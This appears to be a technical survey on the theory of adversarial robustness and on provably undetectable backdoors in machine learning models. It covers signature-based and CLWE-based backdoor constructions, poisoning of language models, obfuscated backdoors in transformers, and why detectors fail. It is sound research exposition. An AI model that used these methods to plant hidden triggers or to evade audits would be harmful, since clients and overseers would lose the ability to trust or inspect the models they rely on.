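Robust learning could be hard even if cryptography were impossible. Gourdeau and colleagues assumed only that some class of rules is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, and theorists believe this assumption is too weak to imply that one-way functions exist.

The hard tasks also give little evidence that photographs are difficult for a learner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a cryptographic lower bound is only as strong as its assumption and the distribution it uses, and that real data may have structure, such as smoothness, that the construction lacks. In the task built from F_k, changing one bit of x gives an unrelated value of F_k(x), so a learner can't predict that value from examples with similar x. Similar photographs usually show the same kind of object, so a learner can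 use the ones it has seen to help classify new ones.

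## Robustness against attackers with limited computing power

In the hard tasks described so far, limits on computation hurt the defender, who cannot find or run a robust classifier. Cryptographers rely on the same limits to stop attackers. An attacker with unlimited time could break any encryption that uses a short key for long messages by trying every key, but no real attacker has that much time. A classifier could in principle be safe in the same way. Adversarial examples would exist near most inputs, but no real attacker would have time to find them.

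Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, defined this kind of robustness through a game, as cryptographers usually do. A challenger trains a classifier h, draws a new example x with label y, and gives both to an attacker, who may also query h and draw more examples. The attacker returns an input x′ that differs from x in at most b coordinates, and wins if h(x′) ≠ y. The classifier's information-theoretic risk is the highest probability of winning for any attacker, however slow. This is ordinary robust error, with distance measured by the number of changed coordinates. Its computational risk is the highest probability of winning for an efficient attacker. Computational robustness is useful when the computational risk is much lower than the information-theoretic risk.

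### Attacks that run in polynomial time

The early results were discouraging. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the concentration argument from random bits to every distribution whose n coordinates are independent. If a classifier has a fixed error rate, such as 1%, changing on the order of √n coordinates is again enough to turn nearly any input into one that it gets wrong, so the fraction of the input that an attacker has to change shrinks like 1/√n. Similar bounds hold for high-dimensional spheres, Gaussians and random permutations. The paper left open whether they hold for photographs.

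They also applied the argument to training data, since a training set of independent examples also follows a product distribution. Suppose that 1% of all possible training sets of 50,000 images would lead a deterministic learner to misclassify one particular photograph. An attacker can then cause this mistake 99% of the time by replacing about 680 of the images with other correctly labeled ones.

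These theorems prove that a misclassified point exists near x, but not that an attacker can find it, and testing random nearby points usually fails. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found an efficient attack by adapting one on coin-tossing protocols from cryptography. In these protocols, n parties each send a message, and the messages together determine a random bit. Cryptographers had shown that an attacker who corrupts about √n of the parties can almost fix the bit. In the adapted attack, the messages correspond to the input's coordinates, and the bit indicates whether the classifier is wrong.

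The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and keeps track of p, the probability that the classifier will be wrong if all the remaining coordinates are random. To estimate p, the attacker draws random completions and tests them. For a small threshold τ, the rules are:

1. If some value of the next coordinate would raise p by at least τ, use that value.
2. Otherwise, if the coordinate's actual value would lower p by at least τ, replace it with a value that does not lower p.
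3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

The probability p starts at μ, the classifier's error on unmodified inputs, and ends at 0 or 1, because no randomness remains after the last coordinate. Each change raises p by at least τ on average, and p cannot exceed 1, so the expected number of changes is at most 1/τ. Each unchanged coordinate moves p by less than τ and does not lower it on average, so together these coordinates rarely lower p by more than a few times τ√n. If τ is somewhat smaller than μ/√n, p almost never falls to 0, so the attack almost always makes the classifier err.

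To raise the error from μ to ρ, this attack needs at most (2/μ)·√(n·ln(2/(1 − ρ))) changes on average. The factor 1/μ makes this bound large when μ is small. With 10,000 coordinates, μ = 1% and ρ = 99%, it is about 46,000 changes, and it falls below the number of coordinates only when there are more than roughly 212,000. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) removed this factor with an attack that measures each change by its multiplicative effect on p. Their attack needs on the order of √(n·ln(1/(μδ))) changes, where δ is the share of inputs on which it may fail. This matches the existence bound up to a constant factor. They also proved that an efficient attacker has to test points far from x, even though the aim is to find a mistake close to it.

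Limits on computing power therefore protect a classifier very little when the data come from a product distribution. The results do not cover photographs, whose pixels are not independent, or the usual ℓ∞ budgets, because the attacks may change each chosen coordinate by any amount. The attacker also needs to know the correct label of every completion to tell whether the classifier misclassified it.

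### Signing the inputs

Garg and colleagues avoided these attacks by using digital signatures to make the coordinates depend on each other. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If one-way functions exist, there are signature schemes in which no efficient attacker can forge a signature on a new message.

The construction starts with any task and any fragile classifier h. For example, h might be wrong on 5% of unmodified inputs, but on 90% when an attacker can change 50 bits. In the new task, every input x comes with a signature. If the signature is valid, the new classifier outputs h(x). Otherwise, it outputs a special symbol ⋆, which means that someone has tampered with the input.

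The classifier also needs the public key. If all inputs shared one key, the learner would have to receive it separately from the training examples, and anyone who could supply that extra information could supply a robust classifier instead. Garg and colleagues therefore generate a new key pair for each input and attach the public key to it. An attacker could then substitute a different public key and sign anything with the matching secret key, so the construction stores the public key in an error-correcting code. As long as the attacker's budget is below the number of errors the code can correct, the classifier always recovers the original key.

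An attacker can still damage the signature, and flipping a single bit may be enough. The classifier then outputs ⋆, which does not count as a win for the attacker because the classifier detected the tampering. Outputting ⋆ on an unmodified input counts as an error, so the classifier cannot do well by rejecting everything. If the attacker finds another valid signature for the same x, the classifier still outputs h(x). To win on an input that h gets right, the attacker has to change x and forge a valid signature for the new version. The computational risk is therefore at most 5% plus a negligible amount.

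Suppose the encoded key has 100,000 bits, the code corrects 12,500 errors and a signature has 500 bits. An attacker with unlimited time changes 50 bits of x, tries signatures until it finds a valid one, and replaces the original signature with it. This attacker succeeds on 90% of inputs with at most 550 changes. An efficient attacker succeeds on at most 5% of inputs with 12,500 changes, even if that many changes could replace all of x.

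This gap concerns one particular classifier, and another classifier for the same task might also withstand attackers with unlimited computing power. Garg and colleagues therefore applied the construction to a task that no efficient learner can learn robustly, such as those of Bubeck and colleagues or Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan. For the resulting task, every classifier that an efficient learner finds is vulnerable to unlimited attackers, but a classifier that is robust against computationally limited attackers exists.

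Some systems cannot refuse to answer, such as a car that has to act on a traffic sign even if the image looks suspicious. For this case, Garg and colleagues built a task in which the signature itself determines the label. An input contains a message x, many copies of one string, and a public key, with error-correcting codes protecting x and the key. The string is a valid signature of x only in class 1. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid, so an attacker who wants to turn a 1 into a 0 has to damage every copy, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature, but an efficient attacker cannot forge one. An attacker with unlimited computing power can, and so fools the classifier on all of class 0, which is half of all inputs. Unlike the first construction, this one cannot be added to an existing task.

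Neither construction makes a classifier better at recognising anything. In the first, h is as fragile as before, and all the protection comes from the signature. Photographs don't come with signatures, so someone trustworthy would have to sign each one before an attacker could alter it. Signing would not help against an attacker who puts a sticker on a traffic sign before the camera records it. An attacker could also make the classifier reject any image by flipping one bit, and ordinary image compression would have the same effect.

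Garg and colleagues left open whether a natural task such as image classification can have useful computational robustness. They were hopeful because a large input can be changed in exponentially many ways, so efficient search may be much weaker than unlimited search. They also suggested that certified defences, which guarantee safety against every attacker, might achieve better bounds if they considered only efficient attackers. Experience with neural networks is less encouraging, since the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had also hidden adversarial examples without removing them, though none came with a proof that finding the examples was hard.

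### A gap implies hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose efficient attackers succeed against a learner's classifiers at most 10% of the time, while unlimited attackers succeed at least 60% of the time. Suppose also an efficient program can generate the data and check whether a change is within the budget. Then another efficient program can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, although no efficient algorithm can find one except with negligible probability.

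To construct such a formula, the program trains a classifier h and draws an example x with label y. It then writes the statement "h gives some x′ within the budget of x a label other than y" as a logical formula, which is possible because a computer can quickly check any proposed x′. A solution to the formula is an adversarial example, so at least 60% of the formulas have solutions, but an efficient algorithm can solve at most 10%.

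The program then combines 1,000 of these formulas into one that requires solutions to at least 350 of them. About 600 or more have solutions, so the combined formula almost always has one too. If an efficient algorithm could nearly always solve the combined formula, it could be used to solve a single original formula about 35% of the time, by hiding that formula at a random position among 999 others. This contradicts the 10% limit, so every efficient algorithm must fail on a noticeable share of the combined formulas. Requiring solutions to many combined formulas reduces an efficient algorithm's chance of success to almost nothing. The same argument works for any gap between the share of formulas that have solutions and the share an efficient algorithm can solve, as long as the gap shrinks no faster than 1 divided by a polynomial.

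Computational robustness therefore requires that no efficient algorithm exist for solving logical formulas. With such an algorithm, efficient attackers would be as successful as unlimited ones on all such tasks. Degwekar and colleagues had proved a stronger result for tasks that are hard to learn robustly, showing that under their conditions such tasks yield one-way functions. Garg and colleagues do not know whether a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers also yields one-way functions, because a one-way function needs a program that generates each problem together with its solution, and the program here generates the formula without knowing any adversarial example.

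### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

Głuch and colleagues dropped the perturbation budget and let the attacker send any set of inputs. Their main theorem states that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things. All three definitions involve a small error level ε and limits on each side's computing power:

- **Watermark.** An owner trains a classifier with error at most ε and prepares a set of test inputs that look like ordinary data. Anyone who has the classifier but little computing power gets more than 2ε of them wrong. Someone who trains a new model from scratch, with as much computing power as the owner, can keep the error below that level. The owner can therefore use the test inputs to recognise a stolen copy.
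- **Adversarial defence.** A defender trains a classifier with error at most ε and shows it to an attacker, who sends back a set of inputs. The defender accepts ordinary data but rejects any set on which the classifier gets more than 7ε wrong.
- **Transferable attack.** An attacker produces inputs that look like ordinary data, and every defender within the limit on computing power gets more than 2ε of them wrong, whatever model the defender uses.

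The proof is based on a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice submits an accurate classifier and a set of inputs. Bob receives the classifier together with either Alice's inputs or ordinary data. He has to label the inputs and can flag them as suspicious. If the inputs came from Alice, Bob wins by labelling them well or by flagging them. If they are ordinary data, he wins only by labelling them well and not flagging them.

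Each player's strategy is a circuit with at most s logic gates. There are finitely many such circuits, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a best random mixture of strategies. A mixture of about s·log s circuits is nearly as good as the best mixture, and a single circuit of size about s², up to logarithmic factors, can run all the circuits in it.

If Bob usually wins, Bob's mixture provides a defence. The defender trains a classifier, runs the mixture on incoming inputs, and rejects them if the mixture flags them or if its labels differ from the classifier's on more than a fraction 3ε of them. If the defender accepts inputs of which the classifier mislabels more than 7ε, the mixture must have mislabelled more than 4ε without flagging them, so Bob has lost. If Bob does not win often enough, Alice's mixture produces ordinary-looking inputs that weaker opponents label badly.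 These inputs are a watermark if someone with Alice's computing power can label them well after training from scratch. Otherwise they are a transferable attack.

The theorem helps to explain why adversarial examples made for one network sometimes fool others and sometimes do not. Florian Tramèr and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that these examples transfer between accurate but fragile models, but they also found exceptions. Głuch and colleagues argue that transfer depends on how much computing power the attacker and defender each have. They also derive a rule of thumb that a defender needs about T² steps against an attacker with T steps, if a defence exists at all. However, the theorem does not provide a way to find the defence, so the failure of one T² method is weak evidence that none exists.

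The proof also guarantees only that the defence does slightly better than tossing a coin. It accepts ordinary data with a probability of at least 13/24 and misses a successful attack with a probability of at most 11/24. Because the proof treats each input size separately, a task may have a defence at some sizes and a transferable attack at others.

To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues used fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The inputs are points on a circle, and a secret line through the centre separates the two classes. Half the examples are encrypted, along with their labels. With ε = 1%, an attacker can estimate the line from a few hundred examples, then choose points close to it and encrypt them. A defender limited to about 10,000 steps can reduce the overall error to about 0.1%, but those errors cluster near the line, so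 about 10% of the attacker's encrypted points get a wrong label. The attacker encrypts only half the points, to match the ordinary data, so the total error is about 5%, well above 2ε. The defender cannot reject the difficult points because they look like any other encrypted ones. Strictly speaking, this example falls outside the main theorem, since an encrypted input has many correct answers, one for each possible encryption of its label.

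Transferable attacks are impossible on simpler tasks, where the correct classifier comes from a class whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the input size. On these tasks, a defender with polynomial resources can withstand even attackers with unlimited computing power, if the defender is allowed to reject suspicious inputs.

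## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank can easily check its accuracy on past applications that Snoogle never saw. But Snoogle may have built the classifier so that a small secret change to any application gets it approved. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells each customer what to change, such as the last few digits of the amount. Random tests would almost never include an application with the secret change.

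Before 2022, researchers who hid backdoors in neural networks and researchers who built detectors repeatedly defeated each other's methods, but neither group could prove much. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the team, compares this to the cryptography of the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that seemed to work but had no general theory behind them. In a paper presented at FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the team defined undetectability as cryptographers would and proved that Snoogle can achieve it under standard assumptions.

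### Two kinds of undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of efficient algorithms. The first, Backdoor, is a training procedure. It outputs a classifier h̃, which answers +1 or −1, and a secret key bk. The second, Activate, takes any input x and the key, and returns an input x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Here γ is the perturbation budget. If h̃ was right about x, then x′ is an adversarial example.

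Whether a backdoor is undetectable depends on what the client expected to receive. The definition therefore refers to an honest training algorithm, Train, and requires the classifiers from Backdoor and Train to be computationally indistinguishable, whatever the data. There are two main versions:

- **Black-box undetectable:** no efficient tester can tell the classifiers apart by choosing inputs and looking at the answers.
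- **White-box undetectable:** no efficient tester can tell them apart even with a complete description of the model, including every weight.

The names describe what the tester can see. Snoogle controls the training in both cases.

Both versions imply that the backdoored classifier is about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise measuring its accuracy would expose it. For the same reason, activated inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data. The white-box version also requires the model to look like something that Train would produce. In 2021 Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon described a model that fits its training data, is wrong nearly everywhere else, and still looks to any efficient tester like a model that generalises well. Their model does not meet the white-box definition because it is an obfuscated program, meaning one deliberately made unreadable,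 and ordinary training never outputs such a program.

### A signature check beside any classifier

Garg and colleagues had used digital signatures to protect a classifier from tampered inputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues used them to make a classifier vulnerable to anyone who holds the signing key.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* first explains the idea with a simple checksum. Snoogle divides the input's coordinates into n groups (n is around 2,048) and picks a secret bit for each. An added part of the network checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even, as its secret bit specifies. If all n groups match, the network gives the answer stored in the sign of one chosen coordinate. Otherwise it behaves as before. A given input matches by accident with probability 2^(−n), but anyone who knows the bits can make any input match by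 flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group.

The weakness of this version is that anyone who reads the network learns the bits and can use the backdoor too. Replacing the checksum with a signature solves the problem. Snoogle treats each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and space for a signature σ. The backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

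h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

where h is the original classifier. The network contains only the public key. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle sets y to the answer it wants, signs w and y with the secret key, and writes the signature into the input. If signatures have n bits, this changes at most n + 1 coordinates.

The changes can be very small. A common type of signature has 512 bits, so Snoogle could store one, together with y, in the lowest bits of 513 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. No value would change by more than 1/255, well within the usual budget of 8/255.

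The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the secret key would be forging a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do. The tester's queries get the same answers from both classifiers, except with negligible probability, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. Even a tester who reads all of h̃ cannot find an input where it differs from h, because signature schemes are designed to stay secure when everyone knows the public key.

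The only assumption is that one-way functions exist. Moni Naor, Moti Yung and John Rompel proved around 1990 that any one-way function can be turned into a secure signature scheme. Nearly all modern cryptography also needs one-way functions, so if they don't exist, the cryptography protecting the bank's other systems is probably breakable too.

However, a tester who reads the code will notice a signature check that honest training would not have produced, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable. The team tried to make the check less conspicuous by using a lattice-based signature scheme, which lets the check fit into a four-layer network that uses threshold units and sine functions. These layers would add little to a large network, but the team could not prove that the result looks natural.

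### Copying the backdoor or training it away

A customer who buys one cleaned profile might try to work out the method and sell it to others. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing backdoored inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Their definition compares two attackers. One receives the model and can request backdoored versions of any inputs it chooses, while the other receives only the model. For every efficient attacker with the extra help, there must be an efficient attacker without it that finds new adversarial examples almost as often.

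The comparison is necessary because h may have adversarial examples of its own, which anyone might find. The definition also excludes reused inputs. Otherwise, an attacker could take a backdoored input it has already received, pair it with a slightly different starting point and present the pair as new.

The signature backdoor meets this definition. If an attacker with the extra help finds a new adversarial example, it cannot contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so it must exploit an ordinary weakness of h. An attacker without help could have found it too, by putting a fresh public key into the model, signing all the requested inputs with the matching secret key, and running the same attack. Every input to h̃ has an adversarial example, but if h has no weaknesses of its own, nobody without the key can find one.

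The backdoor can also survive if the bank trains the model a little further on its own data, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call persistence. Gradient descent adjusts a weight only if a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss. On any input the bank can produce, the signature check outputs "no", and if the check ends in a threshold or ReLU unit, tiny changes to its weights do not alter that output. All gradients inside the check are then zero, so further training leaves it unchanged, while the rest of the network can still learn.

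They also proved more generally that any network with a yes-or-no answer can be rewritten so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss function. The construction places three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. A change to one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so the derivative with respect to every weight is zero. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper. In practice, a client would probably become suspicious of a model that further training doesn't change. The theorem also covers only gradient-based methods, so a client could still alter many weights at once in some other way.

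### Tampering only with the random numbers

Suppose the bank is more careful and specifies the type of network, the training data and the training algorithm, then inspects every weight of the finished model. For one type of network, Snoogle can follow all these instructions and still plant a backdoor by cheating only in how it draws random numbers.

These networks use random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. Such a network has one hidden layer of m units, and its answer is

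h(x) = sgn( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

where the sum runs over the m units and sgn is the sign. Each gᵢ is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training leaves both unchanged and adjusts only the weights wᵢ, using any method for learning a linear classifier. Each cosine is called a feature. It is a wave running through the space of inputs, and gᵢ sets its direction and frequency.

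Snoogle hides its key in the vectors gᵢ with the help of continuous learning with errors (CLWE). In this problem, an algorithm receives many pairs (y, z), where each y is a standard Gaussian vector. Either every z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

Here s is a secret vector of length 1, γ is now at least 2√d, and e is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation β. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. If the lattice problems behind Bruna and colleagues' proof are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart, even if β shrinks like 1 over a polynomial in d.

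Snoogle takes from this distribution only the vectors y whose z is very close to 1/2. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to s, and researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". It is still computationally indistinguishable from an ordinary Gaussian. Snoogle uses these vectors as the gᵢ and keeps bk = γs as its key. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is therefore almost exactly a whole number plus one half for every i.

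To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the input, so that x′ = x + bk. This advances every wave by a whole number of turns plus half a turn. Whole turns make no difference to a cosine and half a turn reverses its sign:

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + bk⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

For example, suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1, which gives a cosine of 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is 3.5, the new value is 3.6 turns and the cosine is −0.81. Every feature changes sign in the same way, so the whole sum changes sign and the classifier's answer flips. This works for any weights wᵢ, including weights from methods designed to produce robust linear classifiers.

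The noise e makes the half-turns slightly inexact. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the sum is never very close to zero on a valid input, and they choose β small enough that the errors cannot change the sum's sign.

The proof of white-box undetectability is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient test could detect the backdoor from the weights and the training data. Someone given vectors that are either ordinary Gaussians or pancakes could use them as the gᵢ, train the wᵢ honestly and run the test on the finished network. The result would reveal which kind of vectors they had, and nobody can find that out efficiently if the lattice problems are hard.

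The attack would succeed even if Snoogle had to prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data, unless the proof also covered the random numbers. Cryptographers had seen this kind of tampering before in Dual EC DRBG, a backdoored random number generator in a US government standard. The construction is also easy to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) needed only standard numerical software and found no statistical difference from networks without the backdoor.

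A key of length 2√d or more is a large change to the input. Snoogle can shorten it by hiding the pancakes in only k of the d coordinates and filling the others with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The theorem allows k to be any fixed power of d, such as the fourth root. The key then changes k coordinates and has length 2√k, which is about 6.3 when d = 10,000 and k = 10. But the proof of undetectability then relies on a lattice problem in only k dimensions, so a shorter key comes with weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. In 10 dimensions, such lattice problems are easy.

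This backdoor is also easy to copy. Anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract the first from the second to get the key, which works on every other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The honest network outputs +1 if the average of ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) is above a threshold. Snoogle draws the gᵢ with slightly higher variance along a secret sparse direction s, which has at most about √d non-zero entries. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem. Researchers believe this is hard because it is at least as hard as planted clique, the problem of detecting a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network of people. Adding a multiple of s to the input spreads out the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, which raises the average and can turn a −1 into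 a +1.

The guarantee for this version is weaker. Snoogle can change answers in only one direction. The hardness assumption, as stated in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), is also only that a tester's advantage tends to zero as d grows, not that it shrinks faster than every polynomial. And the key gives Snoogle little that others lack. If inputs have length 1 and the variance along s is 2 instead of 1, adding 2s triples the typical size of ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. But anyone can do the same by multiplying the input by 3, which is also a change of length 2. The key's main advantage is that it lets Snoogle change fewer coordinates.

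### Why spectral detection fails

Many existing detectors looked for signs of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds mislabelled training examples that carry a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of a photograph. In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry introduced a spectral detection method drawn from robust statistics, the study of how to estimate quantities from partly corrupted data. For each label, the method finds the direction in which the network's internal representations of the training examples with that label vary most. Poisoned examples tend to lie far out along this direction, so the defender removes the most extreme examples and retrains.

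Snoogle leaves the training data untouched, so there are no poisoned examples to find. Applying the same idea to the vectors gᵢ, by looking for a direction with unusual variance, would also fail. The pancakes are so close together that the vectors' variance along the secret direction is almost exactly 1, as it is in every other direction. Even for a key with only 10 non-zero coordinates, the difference is below 10^(−300), which is too small to detect with any realistic number of vectors.

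Bubeck and colleagues had hidden their robust feature from statistical queries in a similar way. They extended a construction that Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had developed in robust statistics to prove limits on how well efficient algorithms can estimate Gaussians from corrupted data. The spectral detectors came from the same field, but they cannot detect the distributions this construction produces.

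The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers every efficient test, not just spectral ones, because any efficient test that detected the backdoor could also be used to solve the lattice problems. The noise e protects the key from the lattice method of Diakonikolas and Kane.

In the ReLU construction, the secret direction has extra variance, but random fluctuations hide it. If the network has as many units as the input has coordinates, purely Gaussian vectors have a measured variance of about 4 along their most extreme direction, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. A secret direction with a variance of 2 therefore does not stand out. A tester could find it by checking every possible set of non-zero entries, but if 100 of its 10,000 entries are non-zero, there are more than 10^241 sets to check.

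Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted through poisoned labels cannot be this secret. If the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor enters the model only through the labels of training examples, the training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule, so an attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

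Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was based on a cryptographic problem. In practice, the defender's difficulty may be obtaining examples of triggered inputs, which the theorem assumes are available. The theorem does not apply to the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because its key enters through the random numbers and not through the labels.

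### What the backdoors imply for certifying robustness

Goldwasser and colleagues also argued that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness to adversarial examples, for both existing and future training algorithms. If somebody can plant such a backdoor in a training algorithm that always produces perfectly robust classifiers, the result is a classifier for which every input has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can tell it from a robust one.

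If a training algorithm produces robust classifiers that no efficient test can distinguish from backdoored ones, then an efficient program can reliably certify at most a small fraction of them as robust. A reliable program never certifies a classifier that has adversarial examples, so it declines every backdoored one. Since it cannot distinguish these from the honest classifiers, it must decline nearly all of those too, even though they are robust.

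This rules out a general method for deciding, from the model alone, whether any given model is robust, but it still allows certificates for particular models and sizes of change. Whoever trained a linear classifier, anyone can quickly check whether its margin on an input exceeds ε‖w‖₁, the most that an ℓ∞ change of size ε can subtract from the margin. If a training algorithm produces linear classifiers that pass this check, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor that works with changes of that size, because the check would expose it.

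Networks with random Fourier features can also be certified, but only against very small changes. Moving x by a distance r changes the sum inside the classifier by at most 2πr·Σ|wᵢ|‖gᵢ‖, and the answer cannot change as long as that bound is smaller than the sum's absolute value. If inputs have 100 coordinates, so that ‖gᵢ‖ is about 10, and the sum is a tenth of its largest possible value, Σ|wᵢ|, the certified distance is about 0.0016. This certificate is also correct for a backdoored network, but it does not rule out the backdoor, since a key with 10 non-zero coordinates has length 6.3, nearly 4,000 times the certified distance.

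The scope of the argument also depends on whether the certifier can read the model's code. The signature backdoor works with every training algorithm, so a certifier that can only query a model can never certify that model. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by certifying an averaged version of the model instead. But a certifier that can read the code can detect the signature check and refuse to certify the model. Ruling out such certifiers requires a robust training algorithm with a white-box undetectable backdoor.

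### A weakness in the CLWE construction

The construction with random Fourier features does not provide such a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples in these networks than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had not analysed how well an attacker could do without the key.

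Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a backdoor's strength as a ratio comparing the best result of any efficient attacker without the key to the key holder's result. If the strength is above 1, the key holder can do something that no other efficient attacker can. The strength of the CLWE construction is below 1.

The length of the key probably explains this. A step of length 1 in almost any direction moves a typical feature through most of a full wave. The key is at least 2√k long, several times longer than necessary to reverse a feature's sign, but it reverses every feature at once on every input. An attacker who wants to change the answer on a single input needs to reverse only the sum, and can use gradients to look for a much shorter step.

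Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor requires far smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples, which they placed at a distance of about √d. That figure comes from concentration of measure, which gives only an upper limit on the distance, so a particular network may have many adversarial examples that are much closer.

The theorem that no efficient test can detect the backdoor still holds. It implies that an efficient attack that finds adversarial examples in the backdoored networks must succeed almost as often in the honest ones, since otherwise a tester could tell the two apart by running the attack. Together with Christ and Gunn's observation, this means the honest networks were never robust against changes as large as the key. They had no robustness of that size to certify, so this construction gives no evidence that certification is impossible for somebody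 who can see all the weights.

The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, because finding one of its adversarial examples without the key would require forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training algorithm can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues have since built one for a class of deep networks. It is white-box undetectable and has a strength far above 1, but its key produces a different kind of adversarial example, in which two very different inputs get nearly the same output.

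## Undetectable backdoors in deep and pre-trained networks

The white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues cover networks with one hidden layer and random weights. Networks used in practice have many layers, and clients often download pre-trained ones. Several groups have since tried to hide backdoors in such networks. They compare their backdoored models with different kinds of clean model, and how much each result matters to a client depends heavily on that choice.

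### Hiding the backdoor in unreadable code

A signature backdoor works with any classifier, but a tester who reads the network will notice the signature check. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) hide the backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program into an unreadable form with the same outputs. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

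The method of Kalavasis and colleagues is general and extends to language models. It mainly assumes that secure obfuscation exists, which cryptographers have derived from well-studied hardness assumptions. However, obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and they did not demonstrate the method on a real network.

As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, the clean models in this result must also contain obfuscated circuits. Otherwise a tester could flag every model with an unreadable part. The theorem is therefore relevant to a client whose supplier obfuscates all its models, perhaps to protect trade secrets. A client who ordered ordinary training would have good reason to reject an obfuscated model.

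Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues put backdoors in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by building cryptographic functions into the weights. No efficient attacker can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to all the weights. But the construction is not white-box undetectable, so a tester who inspects the weights may still notice that a backdoor is present.

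### Deep networks with a random first layer

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that needs no obfuscation. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input values by a random Gaussian matrix A, which turns them into m features, with m much smaller than n. Training leaves this matrix unchanged.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. The most they stretch any distance is at most β times the least they stretch any other.
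- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as colour values from 0 to 255.

The first condition is fairly natural, because random matrices of this kind are a standard way to reduce the dimension of data. They approximately preserve the distances between data points.

The backdoor produces invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a large change to the input has almost no effect on the output. Bogdanov and colleagues call two different inputs x and x′ δ-colliding for a model M if

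‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

The trainer's key is a vector z of +1s and −1s for which Az is almost zero. Since the first layer is linear, x and x + z produce nearly the same features for every input x, so the later layers produce nearly the same output for both.

Honest matrices have such vectors too. For a typical z, each feature in Az has size about √n. A given z has probability about κ^m of shrinking all m features by a factor of κ, and there are 2^n possible vectors, so the best one achieves κ ≈ 2^(−n/m). With n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 features, the features have size about 100 for a typical vector and about 10^(−28) for the best one.

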